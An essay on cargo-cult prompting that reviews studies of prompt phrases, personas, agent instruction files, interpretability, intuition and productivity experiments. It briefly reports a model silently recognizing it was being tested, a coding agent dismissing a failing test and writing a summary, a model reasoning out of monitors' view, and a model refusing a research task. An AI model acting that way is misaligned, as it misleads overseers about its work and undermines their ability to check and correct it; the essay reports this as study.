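In *Cargo Cult Science*, Feynman (1974) told graduating students at Caltech about South Sea islanders who had seen planes bring in goods during the war and wanted the planes to come back. They made runways, lit fires along the sides, and put a man in a wooden hut with pieces of wood on his head for headphones. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no planes landed. He was criticizing research that follows the outward procedures of science without a serious attempt to find out whether it is wrong. The anthropological idea of a cargo cult was already controversial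 by then, according to the encyclopedia article *Cargo cult science*, but Feynman's point about research doesn't depend on whether he described the islanders fairly.

Cargo-cult practice means copying the outward form of something that worked without knowing or testing what made it work. Superstition doesn't require an earlier success. A student who brings a lucky pen to an exam has no reason to think that pens affect grades, but someone who pastes in a 400-word prompt from a colleague with excellent results is copying something that worked, and some part of it may well have helped. A rule of thumb can also be untested and still be sound. Telling a model which version of a programming language a project uses is good practice even if nobody has measured its effect, because it adds information that the question didn't contain, which "You are a genius" does not.

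Feynman also described the remedy. A psychology student wanted to know whether rats that did A under condition X would still do A under condition Y. He told her to repeat X in her own laboratory first, because otherwise she couldn't be sure that the change to Y had caused any difference. Her professor refused, since someone had already done that experiment. A user who adds "take a deep breath" to a prompt and compares the answer with last week's makes the professor's mistake. The company may have updated the model since then, or the sampler may have drawn a different answer by chance.

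### Willison's spell book

In October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, Simon Willison was telling other programmers that writing prompts was like casting spells. He explained the comparison in *Is the AI spell-casting metaphor harmful or helpful?* (Willison, 2022). Programming languages have specifications that define each command, but prompts have none, so programmers try fragments, keep the ones that seem to work, combine them and trade them with other people. Adding "Trending on artstation" to a prompt improved the pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, but nobody, including its creators, had more than a vague idea why. Willison also liked the comparison because fiction is full of wizards who lose control of forces they don't understand.

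A debate on Twitter convinced him that the value of the metaphor depends on the audience. Engineers would take it as a joke about an odd kind of programming, but he feared the public would take "magic" to mean something "permanently beyond their understanding and control". He decided to keep the spells for technical colleagues and look for better explanations for everyone else. In the essay, he tried describing GPT-3 as a stochastic parrot that can only predict the next word, but this description has problems that Piper and others later pointed out.

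Willison assumes that the magic metaphor poses little danger to engineers because they know it is a metaphor. But when engineers collect and trade prompt fragments, useless phrases can spread too unless somebody tests them. He tells programmers to experiment and expects them to develop an intuition for what works, though the quality of that intuition depends on the feedback they get.

Some anthropologists argue that the comparison with magic applies to everyone who writes prompts. Malefyt and Artz (2026), in *The Magical Power of Words in Large Language Models*, argue that good prompting is a form of ritual magic with three elements: clear and specific language, context, and an ordered sequence of steps. A manager would include the same elements in written instructions for a new employee. Each gives the model information about the task, so these are the parts of prompting that least need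 magic to explain them. *How to do things with prompts*, a post on the blog Making Science Public, compares prompts to the magic words that the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski studied in the Trobriand Islands, but warns readers not to be dazzled. In a note from November 2024, the post adds that what had seemed like magic a few months earlier was now mundane.

### Magic as an excuse

Talk of magic may also benefit the companies that make AI systems. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) is named after a way of talking about deep learning, the training of many-layered networks. This talk presents the systems as magical and beyond present scientific knowledge, but also as accurate enough to reveal people's identities, emotions and character. One example is a 2018 study in which a network guessed sexual orientation from photographs on a dating site. It was right for 81 percent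 of men and 71 percent of women, while human judges were right for 61 and 54 percent. The researchers couldn't say why the network did better and speculated about prenatal hormones. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures took the place of an explanation. They argue that such talk lets makers avoid responsibility for their systems, because they can respond to any harm with "how could we have known?"

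Thomasen and Kellen's law journal article *Smoke & Mirrors* (2025) takes up the idea and describes claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. This is plausible, but most of the evidence so far is about how people talk. Campolo and Crawford's case studies cover game-playing programs, images altered to fool a classifier, and the study of faces, and none describes a company escaping blame by calling its product magical.

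The excuse is also poor because a company that can't explain a particular error can still measure how often its system makes similar errors. The nonprofit that tested chatbots on voting rules did this without examining their parameters.

### How a useless phrase gains a following

Suppose that a model gets a certain kind of task right 70 percent of the time, and that adding "You are a genius" makes no difference. A user tries five tasks with the phrase and five without. If P(k) is the probability of k successes in five tries, the two sets tie with probability ΣP(k)², which is about 0.27. Otherwise either set is equally likely to win, so the probability that the phrase comes out ahead is

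(1 − 0.27) / 2 ≈ 0.36

A user who tests five useless phrases in this way, with new trials for each, has about a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.64⁵) of finding at least one that seems to help. If a thousand people test the same useless phrase, it will seem to help about 360 of them, and they are more likely than the rest to post about it. Once the phrase is in every prompt, the user no longer sees what happens without it, and 70 percent of the answers seem to confirm that it works.

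It takes far more trials to detect a small improvement that is real. If the success rates are p₁ without the phrase and p₂ with it, the number of trials needed for each version is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 70 to 75 percent, n is about 1,250, or 2,500 trials in all, and hardly anyone who recommends a phrase online has run that many.

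The usual alternative is what the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto calls "blind prompting". *Prompt Engineering vs. Blind Prompting* (Hashimoto, 2023) defines it as crude trial and error with little or no testing and only a superficial knowledge of prompting. Hashimoto contrasts it with a procedure he illustrates with a calendar app that has to find the date in entries such as "CorpConf on 11/4". The programmer writes down the correct answer for a set of entries, drafts several prompts, measures each prompt's accuracy on each model, and then weighs accuracy against cost.

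Hashimoto recommends at least a dozen test entries. In his made-up results, the best prompt scores 64 percent and the worst 23 percent. By the formula above, about 20 entries are enough to detect that difference. Adding worked examples to the best prompt raises its score to 68 percent, but detecting that improvement would take about 2,200 entries for each version. A small test set is therefore enough to identify a bad prompt but not to rank the good ones.

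### Politeness, tips and threats

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first in a series from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested the effect of politeness in prompts. The researchers gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, asking each one 100 times with each wording. One wording began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

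The wording sometimes mattered a great deal on single questions. GPT-4o's success rates with "Please" and "I order" differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another, far too much to be luck. Over the whole set, the differences nearly disappeared. When Meincke and colleagues counted the questions a model got right in most of its runs, "Please" was ahead by about 7 points for GPT-4o-mini, while "I order" was ahead by 4 points for GPT-4o. Only the GPT-4o-mini result was statistically significant.

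Someone who tests "please" a hundred times on a favorite question may find a large, real effect, then get the opposite effect on the next question. To learn whether a phrase helps in general, a user needs to test it on many different questions, because repeating the same one only makes a mistaken conclusion more convincing. Polite prompts may be slightly cheaper. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports that prompts without polite wording drew about 14 more tokens of output on average, which cost less than a fiftieth of a cent.

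Some users promise a model a tip. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio et al., 2026) tested this on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Some prompts offered $0.50 for each correct answer, others said there was no pay, and half of each kind also told the model that it was a human participant. A neutral prompt mentioned none of this. Each model did each task 20 times under each of these five conditions, for a total of 3,680 answers per condition. Average accuracy was between 68.1 and 68.6 percent in every condition. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points, so if tips help these models on such tasks, they help very little.

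Belotti and colleagues go too far when they explain the result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust because the wording of a prompt doesn't alter the underlying computation. The procedure for producing each token stays the same, but a prompt can change how many tokens a model produces, and therefore how much computation goes into an answer. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), threatening a small model, Mistral 7B, with a loss of money increased its average output from 452 to 470 tokens and raised its rating of its own motivation from 81 to 89. Its performance did not improve under the threat, and it got slightly worse when the prompt offered money instead.

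Emotional appeals have done little better. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that when people wrote the emotional additions to prompts, encouraging ones raised accuracy by 2.2 percent, the largest change for any emotion, and angry ones lowered it by 0.1 percent. The paper concludes that the benefit for factual accuracy "remains uncertain".

### Expert personas and the Star Trek prompt

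Prompts such as "You are an expert in biology" have a more sensible rationale than offering the model a tip. A model has learned from text by experts and by everyone else, and the phrase might make expert text more likely. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine openly available models on 27 sets of questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but giving Gemma-2-27B a very narrow specialty made its results worse on 22 percent of the sets and better on half as many. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, did more damage, lowering accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. An elaborate persona copied from the internet may therefore contain harmful details along with useful ones.

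For open-ended questions, an expert persona seems to change the style of the answer more than its quality. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that an expert role "does not confer expertise that the model does not possess". In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without personas, and another model graded the answers on a five-point scale. Choosing a suitable expert for each question raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The gain in depth is less certain than the loss of clarity, because the grading model may have scored technical vocabulary as depth. The overall average hardly changed. Personas helped slightly with requests for advice, especially about medicine and psychology, and hurt when the user wanted an explanation.

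The most famous strange prompt comes from an experiment with older models. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested 60 combinations of encouraging phrases, such as "This will be fun!", on grade-school math problems. They also used software to search for better prompts by having each model write its own. For one set of 50 problems, Meta's open model Llama2-70B wrote a prompt that included the phrase "plot a course through this turbulence" and started the answer with "Captain's Log". Battle and Gollapudi concluded that expressing a fondness for Star Trek could improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

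Their tables support this much less than the story suggests. With the Star Trek prompt, the model solved 66 percent of the 50 problems that the software had used to choose that prompt. On 50 other problems, it solved 52 percent with the prompt and 60 percent with no such message. The difference is only four problems, so it doesn't show that the prompt was harmful, but it gives no reason to think that it helped.

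The encouraging phrase that scored highest of 60 for the same model on one set of problems got 68 percent there and 44 percent on the other set. The top score in a long list tends to be partly luck. Differences between prompts also shrank as the test grew. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, the standard deviation of the 60 scores was 6.6 points on 10 problems and 1.8 points on 100. Most of the apparent difference between phrases therefore came from which problems were in the test. Encouragement may still have helped this model a little, since its average over all 60 prompts was 40 percent on the 100 problems, against 35 percent with no message.

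### Instruction files for coding agents

Instruction files for coding agents spread among professional programmers before anyone had tested the practice properly. More than 60,000 public software projects contain one, usually called AGENTS.md. The companies that make the agents recommend these files, and some agents can write them automatically.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less popular ones. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first group and 2 points on the second, while files written by the projects' own developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the model-written files increased costs by 20 percent or more.

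Many of the instruction files include an overview of the project, meant to help the agent find the right place to work. Agents took just as many steps to reach a relevant file with the overviews as without them. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt.

A smaller experiment suggests why the files make so little difference. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks, three times with the files and three times without. Claude Code succeeded in 25 of 45 runs with the files and 24 of 45 without them. Codex succeeded in 29 of 51 with them and 30 of 51 without. Khatri then examined attempts that had nearly succeeded. In one, the agent should have written code to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote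 code that tried again after a failure. A description of the project would not have prevented this mistake. Khatri calculates that reliably detecting a 10-point improvement would take 120 to 200 tasks, so this experiment could easily have missed one. The larger study makes a benefit of that size unlikely, at least for ordinary Python projects.

### Wordings that survived testing

"Let's think step by step" easily passed the same test, though it looks as much like a spell as "This will be fun!" Llama2-70B solved 63 of 100 problems when Battle and Gollapudi's template had it write out its reasoning after these words, and 18 when the template asked for only the number. The extra computation that comes with written reasoning probably explains the difference. Many current models write out their reasoning without being asked, so the phrase probably adds little for them. A user who still puts it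 in every prompt without checking again whether it helps may have turned a good technique into a cargo-cult practice.

Telling the model how to format its answer also helped in the Wharton experiment. When a question counted as correct only if the model got it right in all 100 runs, this instruction raised the score by about 9 points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o-mini. When a simple majority of runs was enough, it made no clear difference. The instruction made the models more consistent but gave them no new knowledge. Some of the gain may also have come from answers that were easier for the scoring software to read.

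Specific instructions change what coding agents do, even when they don't raise the success rate. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. One file in Khatri's experiment included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23 percent sooner. The result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the fact, but it makes sense because the agent had no other quick way to learn that the tests were slow.

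These instructions all tell the model something it needs or give it room to work, which is a useful but imperfect guide to which phrases are worth testing. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes models as "cajoled, not programmed" and warns that details can matter a great deal for no obvious reason. In its case study, the best results came from a prompt that software found automatically and a human then revised. Given the Star Trek prompt, anyone who uses such software should test the winning prompt on problems that weren't used to choose it.

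### Whether talk of magic causes ritual

A user has the same 36 percent chance of being fooled by five trials whether they think of the model as a wizard or as matrix multiplication. Random outputs are enough to make a useless phrase appear to work. The model's opacity makes this false success hard to dismiss, because nobody can tell from reading the phrase that it had no effect. In an ordinary program, a programmer can often see that a line does nothing and delete it.

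People who know how these systems run have the same difficulty. Campolo and Crawford quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the success of deep learning "a kind of magic", and Google's François Chollet, who compared the ways people adjust learning algorithms to "folklore and magic spells". Chollet was criticizing other experts. Battle and Gollapudi, both engineers, found it "surprising and irritating" that trivial changes to a prompt mattered, yet they still gave too much credit to a Star Trek prompt. The programmers who wrote AGENTS.md files were following official advice that sounded reasonable, not treating the agents as magical. Feynman was addressing scientists when he warned that "you are the easiest person to fool".

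Beginners seem to be worse at this. *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (2024) cites earlier research in which novices drew general conclusions from single observations and so made no systematic progress. But beginners differ from engineers in many ways besides how they describe the model. They may also have less practice with experiments or less time to run them.

Magical framing could still make the habit worse. Someone who believes that a model is permanently beyond understanding has little reason to run the prompt again without the phrase, and may also be keener to use the model. None of these studies separates this effect from those of randomness and opacity. An experiment could describe the same model to some users as magical and to others as an algorithm, then give everyone a useless phrase to try. Half of each group would use a version that always gives the same answer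 to the same prompt, and the other half would use the usual random version. If the description matters, users told that the model is magical should be more likely to keep the phrase and less likely to try the prompt without it. If randomness is the main cause, both groups should keep the phrase more often with the random version.

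## The argument that only experienced users can guide the use of opaque systems

A user can't tell by reading a prompt which parts of it help, and few people will run enough trials to find out. Some conclude that long practice is the only way to learn how to use a model, and that everyone else should therefore follow the intuition of the most experienced users.

The argument has three premises. Developers don't publish a specification of what a model will do with each request. Knowing how a model works doesn't let anyone predict its answers. But people who use models every day learn what works. If all three are true, these users' intuition seems to be the only guide available.

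### Mollick's wizards

Ethan Mollick, who helped run the Wharton experiment on polite prompts, argues that people learn to use these models through practice, though he doesn't claim that only experienced users can guide others. Willison has collected some of his remarks. In July 2023, Mollick complained that no AI company seemed to have written any documentation for users, who had to learn from Twitter influencers instead, which he called "documentation-by-rumor". In March 2024, he estimated that fewer than 5 percent of his audiences had spent the ten hours it takes to get to know an advanced model. He called his review of a new Google model "tasting notes", which reminded Willison of Matt Webb's talk of being a language model sommelier.

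Companies now publish much more than they did in 2023, including system cards and, in Anthropic's case, a constitution for Claude. But these documents don't specify behavior the way the documentation for a sorting function does. A sorting function puts any list in order, and anyone can check the result. Nobody could write a comparable rule for giving good advice about a lease, so the premise about specifications is still true.

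Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* compared AI to an intern whose work people guide and correct. By September 2025, he thought a wizard was often a better comparison. In *On Working with Wizards*, published in One Useful Thing, he describes three jobs in which he made a vague request and had no part in what followed.

First, Mollick gave Google's NotebookLM his book and about 140 newsletter posts and asked for a video about what had happened in AI since the book. He checked every fact in the video and found no substantive errors. He then asked GPT-5 Pro to criticize the methods of his first major academic paper, which had taken him over a year to write and had passed peer review. In under ten minutes, it produced a detailed critique, apparently after running its own simulations. It also found a small, previously unnoticed error involving numbers in two tables that the paper didn't explicitly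 connect. Finally, he had Claude Opus 4.1 turn a teaching spreadsheet about a desk manufacturer into one about a cheese shop. He would have assumed fewer business days per year than Claude did, but he considered this a difference of opinion.

Mollick concludes that "competence and opacity rise together", because people most need these tools for work they are least able to check. He advises users to practice until they can sense when AI is likely to be wrong, and to ask whether a result is useful enough for its purpose, since they often can't confirm that it is completely correct.

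Mollick's three examples support the value of knowing the subject more than the value of experience with AI. He could check the video, the critique and the spreadsheet because he had written the posts, the paper and the original exercise. An accountant who had never used a chatbot could also have questioned the number of business days. So when people say that experienced users should guide everyone else, it matters whether they mean people who know the model or people who know the subject.

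Mollick's "opacity" also covers two problems with different remedies. First, some products hide the steps they take. A reader replied below the essay that this is a design choice. Claude Code, for example, displays its reasoning and actions as it works, and the reader often steps in after seeing it dismiss a failing test and start writing a summary. Second, even a complete record of the steps wouldn't show why the network produced them, which only research on the network itself could explain.

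### How much of a model researchers can explain

*LLMs are weird, man* argues that the opacity of language models differs in kind from that of other technology. Few people can explain how a zipper works, but anyone who made the effort could find out, which isn't yet true of a language model. Researchers have made progress since the post appeared, particularly in understanding the models' neurons.

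A neuron is a small unit inside a layer. It computes one number, called its activation, from the list of numbers it receives, and then adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that number:

contribution = a × w

Here a is the activation, which depends on the text, and w is the pattern, which stays the same after training. Researchers once found a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts because they have too few neurons. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even by their most generous measure.

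Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the company Goodfire, is now much more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7 percent more have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. The figures depend on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata presents this account as a working hypothesis.

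Other researchers have found supporting evidence by looking at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" for two unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

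The claim that nobody has any idea what happens inside a model is therefore out of date. But describing the parts is much easier than predicting what they will do together. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that only a small share of neurons matters for any one token. When they kept the most active 8 percent of neurons in the specialized sections that handled each token and set the other neurons in those sections to zero, the model's prediction penalty rose by only 2.9 percent.

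inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one did, 21.5 percent instead of 37.9. But it has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At that rate, a 300-token reply involves roughly 86 million contributions. Someone who read a one-line description of each, at one per second, would need more than two and a half years, and would still have to work out how they combine.

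testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up this work partly to anticipate bad behavior before anyone encountered it. A label that fits a neuron on familiar text may not show what the neuron will do in an unfamiliar situation. The forum post also points out that outsiders can't tell how far the results apply to companies' private models.

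Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, and the company increasingly needs partial ones to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025).

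Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn a list of internal numbers into a description in words and the other to recover the numbers from that description. If the recovered numbers are close to the originals, the description must contain much of the information, though some of its statements may still be false. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested without saying so in its output. Lindsey writes that some of Anthropic's monitoring now relies on such tools, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

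Lindsey also gives some support to Mollick's claim about competence and opacity. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a person who reads the reasoning it does write out may learn less about how it reached an answer.

The premise about prediction is therefore correct for an ordinary user, who can't tell from a diagram of the layers or a catalog of neurons whether a chatbot's advice about a lease is right. But intuition is only one of the ways to predict what a system will do without explaining it from its parts.

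### When intuition deserves trust

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote. One of his examples was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into a curve on that side, and at twice the speed, the same lean requires a curve four times as wide. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

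Someone who has used language models for years may have tacit knowledge of them. They may sense that a reply is too smooth, or that an agent is about to get stuck repeating the same steps, without being able to say how they know. Other people can still test tacit knowledge. In Polanyi's example, anyone can see whether the cyclist stays up. Likewise, a person who claims a feel for language models should be able to predict which of 50 requests a model will get wrong.

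In a 2009 article, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when to trust such a feeling. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein admired the intuition of people such as firefighters and nurses. They agreed that the environment has to be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and that the person needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead generally don't. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people without real skill can feel just as sure.

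They also retold the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself.

Programming with automatic tests comes close to meeting both conditions. The tests return the same result for the same code, usually within seconds, so a programmer who works with an agent every day sees hundreds of results and can learn to predict reliably which tasks it will finish. But this feedback covers only what the tests check, so a programmer could become very good at predicting whether code will pass while learning little about whether it is secure.

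Users get more one-sided feedback when a model critiques research papers. An expert can check each error the model reports and gradually learn to recognize false alarms, but gets no feedback on the errors it misses unless someone finds them later. Mollick learned that the error GPT-5 Pro found in his tables was real, but the critique couldn't show him what it had missed. Long experience of this work could therefore make someone good at judging the errors a model reports without teaching them anything about the ones it misses.

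Intuition depends on regularity, which new models disrupt. Some lessons carry over, such as giving a model the information it needs, but a lesson about a particular weakness may hold for only a few months. In the remarks that Willison collected, Mollick accounts for this by recommending that users keep an "impossibility list" of things that AI almost manages and try them again whenever a new model comes out. His example in July 2024 was writing a mystery that is satisfying for the reader to solve.

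Users also have fewer chances to learn how a better model fails, because it fails less often. Suppose a user thoroughly checks 20 answers a week and the company replaces the model after 12 weeks. If the model gets 20 percent of answers wrong, the user will see about 48 errors, enough to notice which requests cause trouble. If it gets 1 percent wrong, the user will see only two or three before having to start again with a new model. Mollick writes that he hasn't found an error in GPT-5 Pro's answers yet. Even if he had thoroughly checked 30 of them, finding no errors would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 10 percent. So if competence and opacity do rise together, users have less reason to rely on their instincts about when a model fails.

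### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment on how well experienced people could judge their own work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the participants as sixteen experienced developers working on their own mature open-source projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) explains that the researchers used real tasks from these projects because much of the earlier evidence came from artificial tasks. For each task, they randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI.

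Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), according to METR (2026). Yet they thought AI was speeding them up (*METR's developer productivity research*, 2026).

These developers were experts in a field with excellent feedback, but that feedback did not show whether AI saved them time. A developer learns within seconds whether the code runs but never learns how long the same task would have taken without AI, because nobody does it twice. Waiting for an agent may also feel easier than typing, and people can mistake less effort for less time. Kahneman and Klein's conditions have to hold for the particular judgment a person is making, and they did not hold for the developers' judgments about time saved.

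The slowdown finding is now out of date, since the experiment used the AI of February to June 2025. METR began a new experiment that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 others, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The raw results suggest that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why the experiment went wrong. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

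One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. This could greatly affect the results. If a developer has one such task and another that takes 10 hours either way, AI reduces the total from 30 hours to 12, a saving of 60 percent. But if the developer submits only the second task, the researchers will measure no saving. METR therefore regards the new data as "very weak evidence" about the size of the effect, though it thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026.

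The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value it, but the earlier experiment is a reason not to treat that reluctance as a measure of speed. AI may also create extra work for other people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied records of work at 718 firms and found that coding agents made programmers more productive, but reviewers then took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. A programmer who has moved on to other work won't notice the extra time a colleague spends on review. *Vibe Coding* cites similar figures from a panel of 22,000 developers, in which review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than individual output.

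### Experts and models choosing experiments

Deciding which experiment to run next takes a kind of tacit knowledge that researchers call taste. They usually learn it over years of working with people who have it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the experimental taste of 20 models with that of 24 people who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

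The test consists of eight AI research problems, such as choosing the data for training a model. The person or model taking the test describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the results. This cycle repeats until 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time have passed. Neither the people nor the models see the code, so they all direct the same opaque system under the same conditions. This makes the test unusually relevant to who can guide such a system.

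Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much processor time each side took to reach the same result:

multiplier = expert's time / model's time

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best human attempt on each problem was the standard. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a run with a human expert cost $9,123.

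The interval is wide because there were few problems, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of them. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the problems to have fast, reliable scores, which are conditions in which Kahneman and Klein would expect intuition to develop. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance. The experts hadn't attempted this harder version, so the lower figure doesn't show that they would have beaten the model at it.

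The experts did have one clear advantage. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the most successful people began by measuring how much the score varied when they changed nothing, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck. This expertise is valuable but not tacit, since anyone can write the rule down in two sentences and give it to a beginner or a model.

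The results also show how quickly intuitions about models can become outdated. On the same four problems, Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.14, compared with 1.12 for Opus 5.0. A researcher who had learned from long experience with Opus 4.5 that AI chooses experiments badly would have been wrong about Opus 5.0. Across all the problems, the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

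Human researchers still seem to be better than models at deciding which problems are worth pursuing, which TasteVal doesn't test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77 percent. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025, had them propose new research, and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

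However, both tests reward agreement with people. A model that recognized a good idea before researchers did would lose points for it. TasteVal scores choices by what happened when the coding agent carried them out, so it is better evidence about who chose well, although it tests a narrower skill.

### Learning what works by controlled comparison

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. During that time, they could compare patients who took it with patients who didn't, so they didn't have to rely on the intuition of experienced aspirin users. People can make the same kind of comparison with language models.

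METR's latest experiment, a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is a good example. METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had AI, nobody had a reason to hold back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The pilot covers only one task and doesn't compare either model with working without AI. But it measured a difference that participants couldn't have found by introspection, and it didn't require any theory of how either model works.

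An office can run a smaller comparison in an afternoon. Suppose a company wants a model to read the amount due from invoices and has 100 old ones whose amounts it knows. It runs two models on all of them. Both are right on 75 invoices and both are wrong on 5. On the remaining 20, model A alone is right 15 times and model B alone is right 5 times. Only these 20 distinguish the models. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 in either direction is

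2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.04

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k invoices from 20. The company has fairly good evidence that model A is better at reading its invoices. When the next model comes out, it can run the same 100 again.

Measurement can also be more useful than partial knowledge of the mechanism. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons that seemed to respond to harmful content and used them to detect it in text. The neurons generally worked better than a keyword search but usually not as well as a classifier, a program trained to recognize harmful text from examples that other people had labeled. For this purpose, labeled examples were more useful than knowing what the neurons do.

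So inexperienced users can also guide the use of opaque systems, but experience still helps a great deal in deciding what to test. A clerk who has handled thousands of invoices knows that credit notes and blurred scans cause trouble, and someone who has worked with many models may suspect that handwritten corrections will too. A test that left these out could give the company a precise but misleading measure of how well the model handles its invoices. Intuition, like Mollick's impossibility list, is a good source of things to test, and a practiced user's suspicion can be worth an afternoon of testing even if it isn't reliable.

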